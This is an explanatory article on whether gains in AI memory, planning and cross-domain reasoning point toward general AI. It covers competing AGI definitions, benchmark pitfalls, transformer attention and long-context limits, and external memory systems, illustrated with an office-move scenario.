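# Memory, planning and cross-domain reasoning as steps toward general AI

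## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI for short, means an AI system with roughly the breadth of a person's mental abilities. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who independently proposed it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Its meaning has since changed. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), the journalist Musser observes that by some older definitions general AI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

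One argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near cites AI's progress in memory, planning and reasoning across subjects. Earlier AI systems lost track of long conversations, failed at jobs with many steps and worked within a single subject. Current ones keep information for longer, make plans and carry them out, and reason about law, chemistry and software alike. On this view, they are gradually acquiring what a general intelligence needs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went further in September 2026 and suggested that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra.

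The argument joins two statements that need different evidence. The first is that memory, planning and reasoning have improved, which can be settled by testing older and newer systems under the same conditions. The second is that this improvement shows general AI to be near. To show this, someone has to define general AI, work out which abilities it requires and estimate how much is still missing. A person can consistently accept the first statement and doubt the second. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and a better calculator would not bring a general system any closer.

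### The three abilities in an office move

Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, planning as the ability to formulate sequences of future actions that serve a goal, and reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and inferences. Cross-domain reasoning may also require knowledge from several fields to reach a single conclusion.

To see how memory, planning and cross-domain reasoning fit together, suppose a firm of forty people has three weeks to move to a new office and asks an AI system to organise the move.

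| When | What has to happen | Memory | Planning | Knowledge from several fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Read both leases and collect staff requests | Keep the date for returning the old keys, and one employee's need for a step-free entrance | Little | Property law, accessibility, budgeting |
| Day 3 | Book movers, an electrician and an internet line | Keep track of which quotes have arrived | Order the internet line first, because it has the longest wait; put the electrician before the desks | Electrical load, networking, insurance |
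| Day 9 | The internet provider postpones by four days | Recall which bookings depended on the old date | Rebuild the rest of the schedule | Judge whether a mobile connection would do and whether the contract allows a claim |
| Day 14 | Cancel the cleaning contract at the old office | Act on a note from day 1 without a reminder | Little | Contract law |
| Day 21 | Move | Apply the requests from day 1 to the seating | Change the loading order when a lift breaks down | Safety rules, handling of heavy equipment |

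Day 14 requires prospective memory, which is psychologists' term for remembering to carry out an intended action at the right time. Day 9 is the hardest entry because the new schedule has to be consistent with a fact about networks, a clause in a contract and a list of earlier bookings.

When such a job goes wrong, the cause is seldom clear from the outcome. If the firm pays for an extra month of cleaning in an empty building, the system may have forgotten the cancellation, left it out of the plan, or misread the notice period. Burnell and colleagues class problem solving as a composite ability for tasks like this, and they concede that researchers have not yet established how a weakness in any one faculty affects practical work.

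### Language models and reasoning models

Nearly all of these systems run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Burnell and colleagues say that converting text into tokens loses information, and cite the trouble models have had counting the r's in "strawberry".

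The calculation depends on weights, which are billions of numbers in a large model. At the start of training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. Training then works through an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce −log *p*, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.69 when the right token has a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. Grammar alone will not bring the average down very far, because predicting how "the capital of Peru is" continues also requires a fact about Peru.

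Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. Information specific to a case has to enter through the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. A model can draw on general knowledge of leases stored in its weights, but this firm's lease has to be in the window. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within the context. The model therefore loses a staff request from day 1 once it drops out of the window, unless something outside the model has saved it.

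A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper for the test of the same name, traces the idea to 2022, when researchers found that prompting a model to produce a "chain of thought" improved its reasoning. Developers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards, to train models to write these steps without being prompted. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as one in mathematics or code. The model writes many attempts, each with its own intermediate steps. The program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training changes the model's weights so that the sequences that led to right answers become more probable and the others less so. Habits such as rechecking a result or abandoning a failed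 approach can spread this way without anyone programming them, because they tend to lead to right answers.

The method works best where results can be checked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says reasoning models can automate a field under two conditions: the underlying model must already cover the field's knowledge, and the field must provide exact feedback on correctness. Code easily meets the second condition, but much of an office move does not, because no program can score whether the staff will be happy with the seating.

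Researchers disagree about what abilities a language model has before it acquires this habit. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that such models only memorise patterns and interpolate between them, citing their poor results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because it requires so much knowledge of the world, and that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Both could be right about the same model, since the puzzle results concern how models cope with novelty and Agüera y Arcas's argument concerns the range of things one can ask of them.

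### Agents, harnesses and the ownership of a result

A model by itself only turns input into output. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model outputs a proposed action, software carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model then outputs the next proposed action. In the office move, an action might be an email to a removal company, and the result might be the company's reply.

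The harness is the software around the model. It determines which tools the model can use, what the model receives at each turn, and what carries over from one turn to the next. Whether the note about the cleaning contract is still there on day 14 may depend far more on the harness than on the model's weights.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, indicate the size of the effect. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. Extra reasoning effort cannot explain the gap, because the adapter run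 used the lower reasoning setting. A widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the standard harness. The Next Web had printed this comparison without mentioning the different setups, and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The 99.9% figure measures the model and the adapter together. It is relevant to someone who will use both, but a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge an awkward consequence, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The same problem affects the claim that AI memory has improved, because a developer can improve what a system retains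 over three weeks without changing the model.

### Three definitions of general AI

**Efficient learning.** In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems begin with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. ARC Prize, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match "the learning efficiency of humans".

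Memory is part of this definition as one of the ways experience becomes skill. Chollet names it explicitly, along with fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems. Planning became prominent with the later tests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists it as one of four components of the intelligence an agent needs, along with exploration, modelling and goal-setting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's competition, includes both planning and memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires.

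*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

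Memory makes up 30% of the score, because working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval are three of the ten abilities. Planning is one of five parts of a single ability, "on-the-spot reasoning", along with deduction, induction, theory of mind (attributing mental states to others) and adaptation. A system that could not plan at all would lose only part of one tenth of the total, which seems little for an ability that the office move requires so often.

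**Levels of performance and breadth.** *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Its "Competent AGI" level comes closest to most older ideas of general AI. A system at this level must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

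Memory and planning are not separate criteria in this scheme, because Morris and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes rather than how it does so. They mention reasoning only as one of the kinds of task that a future test should include. They also don't specify which tasks make up the range or what share of them a system must master. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised the scheme for treating breadth as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of breadth instead.

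The same advance can therefore count under one definition and not under another. If a developer trains a model on a very large number of solved problems, the model's performance may rise a level in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, while Chollet would discount the gain as a product of the training data. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the definitions measure three different quantities. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that only a performance-based definition supported it. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are one scholar's reading, but the mismatch between the definitions is clear from their wording.

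### Benchmarks and what can go wrong with them

A benchmark is a set of problems or environments with known desired outcomes and a rule for scoring. Chollet lists three advantages: anyone can repeat the test, every system is given the same problems, and another run costs little. He also warns that developers who optimise for one score tend to take shortcuts on anything the score doesn't measure.

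A score means little without a human baseline, which is the performance of people on the same tasks, and the meaning of "human level" depends on which people are tested. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system and with the same instructions and tools. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who already have the relevant skill. This is a much higher standard, because the median bookkeeper, for example, is far better at bookkeeping than the median adult.

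Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect recall rather than the reasoning the tester hoped to measure. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an example from the earlier ARC puzzles, which encode colours as integers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the correct code for the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that puzzles of this type were common in the training data, but it does not prove that the secret test items had leaked. Even without a leak, a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that the secret puzzles are largely familiar to it. Private test sets, the usual protection, do not prevent this unless their contents differ markedly from anything public.

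Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. Burnell and colleagues imagine a test of memory for historical events in which the system may search the internet. A perfect score would then reflect its skill at searching. Chess raises the same problem. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so Chollet accepts such play as a sign of a general ability to learn. But a chess program's skill may come entirely from its designers, in which case playing equally well is no evidence that it could learn anything else.

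## How much a model can hold and use in its context window

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017). A transformer draws on earlier text through a calculation called attention. In the office move, attention lets a clause in the old lease affect an email the model writes on day 14, as long as the clause is still in the window.

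### How attention works

The model converts every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. Within each layer, attention takes five steps:

1. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder and the value like the folder's contents.
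2. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far. This means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A large dot product indicates a good match.
3. It divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
4. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
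5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products.

In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. These scores are divided by √d because dot products tend to get larger as vectors get longer, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores left the training procedure with almost no signal for adjusting the model's weights. If three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0 after the division, softmax gives them weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value.

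Later tokens get a weight of zero because the model has to predict them. Each layer also runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices, because a single head would average together everything it picks out.

Attention connects the first token in the window to the last in a single step. Recurrent networks, the earlier standard, passed information one token at a time, so a fact from the beginning of a long text had to be preserved through thousands of updates.

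### What the system stores for each token

Later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the system calculates these once and keeps them in the key-value cache. It has no need to keep the queries, because each query matters only while the model processes its own token. The cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

for each token, where the 2 stands for one key and one value.

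Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), with a head size of 128 (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026). At 2 bytes per number, storing the keys and values for each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. The full window of 131,072 tokens needs about 43 GB, more than half the memory of one of the 80 GB chips Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. The same tokens stored as plain English text would take up about half a megabyte.

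Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values. If each of the 64 attention heads had its own set, the cache would be eight times larger, about 344 GB.

Storage grows in proportion to the length of the text, but processing grows faster because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of 131,072 tokens requires about 8.6 billion comparisons per attention head in each layer, and doubling its length roughly quadruples that number.

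### Advertised length and usable length

The advertised window is the number of tokens a system accepts. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis reports a window of one million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A million tokens is about 650,000 English words, so every lease, quote and email in the office move would fit easily.

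Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context*, a comparison of models by researchers at Stanford, that a model can accept a long text without using it well. One reason to expect this is the way developers lengthen the window. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model mainly on stretches of 8,000 tokens and extended the window to 128,000 in a later stage, so the model was trained far less on long texts than on short ones.

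The usable length of a context window depends on the task, so no single number can describe it. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, has compiled results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at one million tokens. These secondhand results show how one model's score changes with the test.

| Test | What the model has to do | A similar demand in the office move | GPT-5.5 at 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | Find one planted sentence | Find the date for returning the keys | 96% |
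| NoLiMa | Find a sentence that shares no words with the question | Connect "uses a wheelchair" with a question about stairs | Not listed |
| MRCR | Tell apart several near-identical items | Pick out the third of five revised quotes | 74.0% |
| GraphWalks | Follow links scattered through the text | Find every booking that depends on the internet date, directly or through another booking | 45.4% |

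The needle-in-a-haystack test places a sentence at a chosen depth in a long document and asks about it. Models had nearly mastered it by 2024, when Llama 3 70B scored 97.5% on a version with several planted sentences. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) explains that the test is easy because the planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it and so stands out. RULER, a benchmark from the same year, extended the idea to 13 tasks, including some that required tracing or combining several facts.

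When a question repeats words from the needle, the fact hidden in a long text, a model can find the answer by matching words. NoLiMa (2025), short for "No Literal Matching", removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to supply the link between the opera house and the city from its weights.

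*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa results for two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Qwen3-4B still scored 75.4% at 32,000 tokens on an easier question-answering task, so whether a model can use that much text depends on the question. Results for models of this size are a poor guide to the largest ones. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) has since made the test stricter by lengthening the text to a million characters and requiring the model to cite the planted sentence, which makes lucky guesses easier to detect.

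MRCR, or multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. It fills the context window with a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. The model then has to reproduce a specific one, such as the sixth. Searching for tapirs isn't enough, because all the poems match about equally well and only their order distinguishes them.

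The current standard is version 2, which uses eight such items. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models advertised as having windows of one million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at that length, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of between 512,000 and one million tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. R&D World reports 26.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, citing Google's evaluation card, and cautions that the 76% is Anthropic's own unverified figure.

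Newer models don't always do better. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to 4.6, at 32.2% and attributes the fall to calibration. Scores can also be low well below a model's maximum context length. Google's largest Gemma 4 models accept 256,000 tokens, according to their Hugging Face page. OraCore reports that at half that length, the best of them scored 66.4% and the 12-billion-parameter version scored 43.4%.

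GraphWalks fills the window with a list of connections between points in a network. In its harder form, the model carries out a breadth-first search. It starts from one point, finds every point connected to it, then every point connected to those, and so on for a set number of rounds. A single missed connection can make every later round wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 93% on texts below 128,000 tokens, according to the tracker AI Stats, so its successor's lower score of 45.4% at one million tokens seems to be an effect of length.

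Scores on long texts rose quickly during 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model scored 79.4% on breadth-first search at one million tokens, against 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures come from matching transcriptions in the Hacker News thread *System Card* and on jc-aiwiki. In November, Google reported 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. Google's figure covers texts from 256,000 to one million tokens, so part of its lead may come from the shorter ones.

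Developers run most of these tests themselves. In LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a ranking of seven models, all seven scores were self-reported and none was verified. Developers can also generate similar networks for training, as they can with the ARC puzzles. If Google's result holds up, current models can follow links across a million tokens, but it is uncertain how well the skill carries over to leases and emails.

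### Why accuracy falls as the input grows

A longer text usually makes a task harder because it contains both more facts to find and more material that could mislead. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the task fixed and changed only the length. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted irrelevant essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word to check that it could still find everything.

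With its input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, as well as it did with short inputs. But its accuracy on those same problems dropped by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. In one example, the model correctly solved for x₃ given that x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces added, it copied out all three equations, worked out that x₂ was 100, and then wrote that x₂ was unknown. Moving the evidence to the end, next to the question, helped only partly. With 30,000 spaces in front, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20 points and that of the similarly small Mistral 7B by up to 17.

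Finally, they masked the filler, so the model gave it no weight and used only the evidence and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%.

One possible explanation is dilution. Softmax weights add up to 1, so every additional token takes a little weight from the relevant one. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. It receives 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Its score advantage would have to increase as the text gets longer for it to keep the same share of the weight.

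Another explanation is that models are unfamiliar with large distances between tokens. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model needs separate position information. Llama uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that their match also reflects the distance between them. If most training texts are short, the model rarely sees large distances in training. Du and colleagues favour this explanation. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* partly supports it, because adjusting the position information raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%. However, the adjusted model scored 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, so it still lost almost half its accuracy at 32,000.

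Neither dilution nor distance alone explains all of the experiments. Dilution cannot explain the loss with masked filler, because masked filler receives no attention weight. When the evidence was right next to the question, distance could not have caused the loss, but the spaces could still have drawn weight away. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone causes the loss, but dilution and distance acting as separate causes would produce the same results.

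Their findings also don't show that searching is no longer a problem, because they deliberately made it easy. They kept the evidence in one piece and placed it at the beginning or end of the context, where models find things more reliably than in the middle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* argues that the main difficulty is finding the evidence, and that may well be right for tasks where the evidence is scattered.

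Larger models lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o added the numbers perfectly at every length but lost 7 points on school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points there. All of these models are at least a generation old, so it is unclear how large the effect is in late 2026.

Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model first recites the relevant passages and then solves the problem from the recitation alone. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy depends on the model finding the right passages, and on RULER, failures to find them made the two small models' results worse.

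### Cheaper forms of attention

Grouped-query attention makes the cache smaller but still compares each token with all earlier ones. Reducing the number of comparisons requires a tradeoff.

Vaswani and colleagues already considered comparing each token only with its neighbours. In a text of one million tokens, a neighbourhood of 4,000 reduces the number of comparisons per head in every layer from about 500 billion to 4 billion. But information can then move at most 4,000 tokens per layer, so a model with 80 such layers could carry it no more than 320,000 tokens, which is too short a distance for a fact on the first page to reach the last.

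Linear attention, a family of methods that drop the softmax, replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In the simplest version, a head of size 128 keeps a table of 128 × 128 numbers, which takes as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The table's size and the work for each new token stay the same however long the text becomes. But the table can return at most 128 different values without mixing them up, and a long lease contains many more tokens than that.

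Sparse attention keeps more of the original ability by selecting a limited number of earlier tokens for each query, wherever they are. The risk is that the selection misses a relevant token, which then contributes nothing. The company Subquadratic, in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), claims a window of four million tokens and a RULER score of 92.6% at that length. It reports that the first word of an answer appears after 10.28 seconds for one million tokens and 45 seconds for four million, roughly in proportion to the length. With full attention, this fourfold increase in length would require 16 times as many comparisons between tokens. The company measured all of this itself, and RULER mostly tests the kind of search that is easiest for models.

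Another way to reduce computation is to delete parts of the text before the model processes it. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* tests LLMLingua-2, a program that removes words it rates as dispensable. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the easier question-answering task fell from 86.4% to 56.2% at only 4,000 tokens, which suggests that the program often deleted the answer.

### A large, exact and temporary store

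A model with full attention keeps a separate record of every token in its context window, which is why a small model could recite hundreds of problems without an error. Human working memory, to which the window is often compared, holds far less and rarely word for word. Models are weaker at using the record, especially when the relevant facts are scattered or resemble one another.

The record is also temporary. Providers sometimes keep a cache to avoid processing the same text again, and Google charges $0.15 per million tokens for cached input to Gemini 4 Neon instead of the usual $3. But the record of the lease is gone once the session closes and the provider deletes the cache. If a new session begins on day 14, the software has to put the lease back into the window in full, as a summary (compaction) or as passages fetched from storage (retrieval).

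## Memory stored outside the model

Systems that keep information outside the model all select what to save, store it, retrieve it when it might be relevant and insert it into the context window. The weights don't change, so a recalled fact reaches the model as ordinary text.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryArena*, describe the cycle with two functions. In a slightly simplified form, M is the store, s the current task and h the record of what the agent has done and seen:

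m = Retrieve(M, s, h)

M ← Update(M, h)

Retrieve runs before each action and supplies the text m for the window. Update runs when the task is over. In the simplest case, Update appends everything and Retrieve returns everything, so the whole history goes into the window. This is the obvious baseline for any memory system.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text. A separate model computes it in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

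cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product and |a| is the length of a. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If a question has the vector (3, 4) and a stored passage has (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A passage with the vector (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a deliberately simple system of this kind, called RAW-RAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering with the help of retrieved text. The system cuts a conversation into slightly overlapping passages of 256 tokens and stores an embedding of each. For every question, it retrieves the 128 passages with the highest cosine similarity to the question. A second model then reranks these passages by reading each one together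 with the question, and the best 15 are kept.

Passing on too few or too many passages hurts performance. On MemoryAgentBench, a test described below, passing on only one passage lowered the score by 11.7 points, and passing on 120 lowered it by 14.6. Leaving out the reranking lowered it by 3.9 points.

### Notes, summaries and retained reasoning

**Note files.** An agent that can edit files can write down selected facts and read them in a later session. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) describes LIGHT, a system that keeps such notes. After each exchange, a model adds the important facts to a scratchpad, and once the scratchpad exceeds 30,000 tokens, another model condenses it to 15,000. LIGHT also retrieves old passages and keeps the latest exchanges. In conversations of 100,000 tokens, removing retrieval made no difference. At 10 million tokens, removing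 retrieval lowered performance by 8.5%, and removing the notes lowered it by 3.7%.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) applies the idea to records of web agents' activity, which run to more than 100 million tokens. One of its methods gives a coding agent a store of files, a list of their contents and tools for inspecting them.

**Compaction** replaces a long history with a summary so that the same job can continue. A cruder alternative is rolling truncation, which discards the oldest messages first. In the office move, truncation would discard the employee's need for a step-free entrance before the recent chatter about quotes. Developers have also trained agents to condense their own histories, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists ReSum and Context Folding as examples.

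**Retained reasoning.** Some harnesses delete a reasoning model's intermediate steps after each action, leaving a record of its actions but not the plans behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model GPT-5.6 Sol then had to reinterpret its situation at every step. Keeping the reasoning also has a drawback, because a mistaken conclusion stays in the context window and can mislead later decisions.

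ChatGPT uses several of these methods. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex retain reasoning within a conversation and compact the conversation when it gets too long. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) describes ChatGPT's memory across conversations as a combination of tracked user preferences and retrieval from earlier chats.

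An early version of ChatGPT's memory did poorly in *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). People talked to the assistant over three to six sessions and then asked a question in a new one. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it had the complete history in its context window. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chats went on. The test dates from August 2024, so it is evidence of how hard the problem is, not of how well today's product works.

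### An address that changes twice

On day 2, the office manager tells the system to have the new desks delivered to Harbour Street, and mentions that drivers need a permit to unload there. On day 6 the floors are still wet, so she changes the address to a warehouse on Mill Road. On day 12, in a message mostly about insurance, she adds that the warehouse is full and the desks should go to a depot on Quay Lane. On day 15 she asks, "Does the driver need a permit?"

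The answer depends on the third address, but her question doesn't mention an address at all.

| Form of memory | What it might contain on day 15 | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | All three messages, word for word | The message from day 2 matches "driver" and "permit" best, so the search returns it and misses the one from day 12 |
| Note file | "Desks go to Mill Road" | The agent overlooked the remark in the insurance message and left an outdated fact in the file |
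| Compaction | "The delivery address has changed twice" | The summary dropped the name of the street |
| Retained reasoning | "Mill Road is private land, so no permit" | The conclusion was right on day 6 and still appears to settle the matter |

A system can reduce the first risk by searching more than once. It might find that the answer depends on the delivery address, then search for the address.

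There is good evidence that missed retrieval is a serious problem for questions of this type. MEME, one of the tests that Bao and colleagues used, includes "cascade" questions, in which a change to one fact affects others that depend on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82% of them when it received just the relevant evidence in the right order. It answered 48% with the whole history in its context window, 4% with RAW-RAG, and no more than 10% with any of the seven other memory systems. The model could usually draw the inference, but the memory systems rarely supplied the evidence for it. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, answered only 2% even with the right evidence, so its obstacle was the inference itself.

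Shortening the record can also hurt performance. When Bao and colleagues replaced RAW-RAG's passages with short extracted facts, its score on MemoryAgentBench fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. The score fell most on tasks that require learning from labelled examples, probably because the extraction broke the examples up. Wu and colleagues also found that reducing conversations to facts about the user lowered overall accuracy, although it helped with questions that require combining information from several sessions.

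### Learning what to update and delete

A store of short facts needs a rule for handling outdated ones, such as an old address. Mem0, a memory system that many studies use for comparison, retrieves entries similar to a new fact and prompts a language model to choose whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or change nothing. According to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), Memory-R1 has the same four options but learns how to choose by reinforcement learning.

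Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, train the part that manages the store as follows:

1. A language model extracts a fact from the conversation, and the system retrieves related entries.
2. The manager, itself a language model, selects one of the four operations and writes the new entry.
3. A second model, which stays fixed at this stage, answers a question using the updated store.
4. The manager earns a reward if the answer exactly matches the reference, and training makes the choices that led to it more probable.

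They also train the answering model, which receives 60 entries per question and learns to filter them.

In the paper's example, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted Buddy, while the trained one rewrote the entry to include both dogs. A fixed rule about similar entries can't handle both this case and the desks, where deleting the old entry is right because the new delivery address replaces the old one.

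Memory-R1, trained on only 152 questions, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 62.7% on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long dialogues, compared with 45.7% for Mem0. A version trained only to imitate GPT-5's choices reached 58.8%, so reinforcement learning added about 4 points of the 17-point gain over Mem0. With Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, it added less than half a point.

*Memory-R2* (2026) gives its manager more cautious instructions. The manager may delete an entry only if a new fact proves it false, not if it is merely outdated, and an update must preserve the earlier information. All three addresses could then stay on record, which would help if the furniture company asked why nobody was at Mill Road. But each entry is limited to 20 words, so it can't record many changes.

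In practice, these managers rarely update or delete memories. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reimplemented the Memory-R1 pipeline and counted 65,411 decisions, of which 1.7% were updates and 1.2% deletions. Bao and colleagues found that updates and deletions together made up 4.4% of Mem0's 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo, and that fewer than half of those had any real effect. When they disabled both operations, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. They argue that a capable model can often work out the current state from the raw record. That seems right for LoCoMo, but the result may also reflect how rarely facts change in its conversations.

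### Tests of recall

Most memory tests give a system a long series of conversations, followed by questions about them. LoCoMo, published in 2024, became the standard test but has well-known weaknesses. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that LoCoMo's ten dialogues average 16,000 tokens, which current models can easily process whole. The paper also excludes 434 of LoCoMo's questions from its main results because a system scores on them by replying that no information is available, which rewards it for having lost the content.

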